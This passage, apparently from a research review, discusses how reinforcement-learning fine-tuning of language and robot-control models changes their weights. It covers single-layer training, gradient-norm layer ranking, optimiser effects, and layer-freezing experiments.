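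Experiments on whole layers show that a model can reach similar performance in several ways. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one layer can match training the full model, with the largest gains in certain middle layers. Gradient norms may help to find these layers. Shi and colleagues ranked five candidate layers in Qwen3-4B-Base by gradient norm, and the order exactly matched the ranking by performance. A random order would match once in 120 times.

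*Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that training a single layer was enough, and that any of four neighbouring layers worked about equally well.

Which weights change in ordinary training depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, so a list of changed weights reflects the training method as well as the skill. *Do We Need Adam?* replaced the usual optimiser, AdamW, with the simpler stochastic gradient descent in reinforcement learning. The models performed as well or better, although training changed fewer than 0.02% of their weights, compared with the 5% to 30% that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

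We can test whether fine-tuning needs to change a particular part of a model by freezing that part and training the rest. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* froze the late layers of models that reason about images, and this eliminated the gains from reinforcement learning. Training the late layers was therefore necessary in that set-up, but the experiment did not separate their attention heads from their MLP blocks. Li and colleagues froze components shared by two tasks to test whether this would prevent forgetting, not to find where the model learns a new skill.

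Shi and colleagues' bottom-half runs come closest to testing whether particular heads need to be trained. The top half of the heads stayed frozen, and the models still improved. Those runs also froze every MLP block, so they may underestimate how well a model can learn without training its top heads. A stricter test would train all the weights except the selected heads. If the model learned the task just as well, training those heads would be convenient but not necessary.
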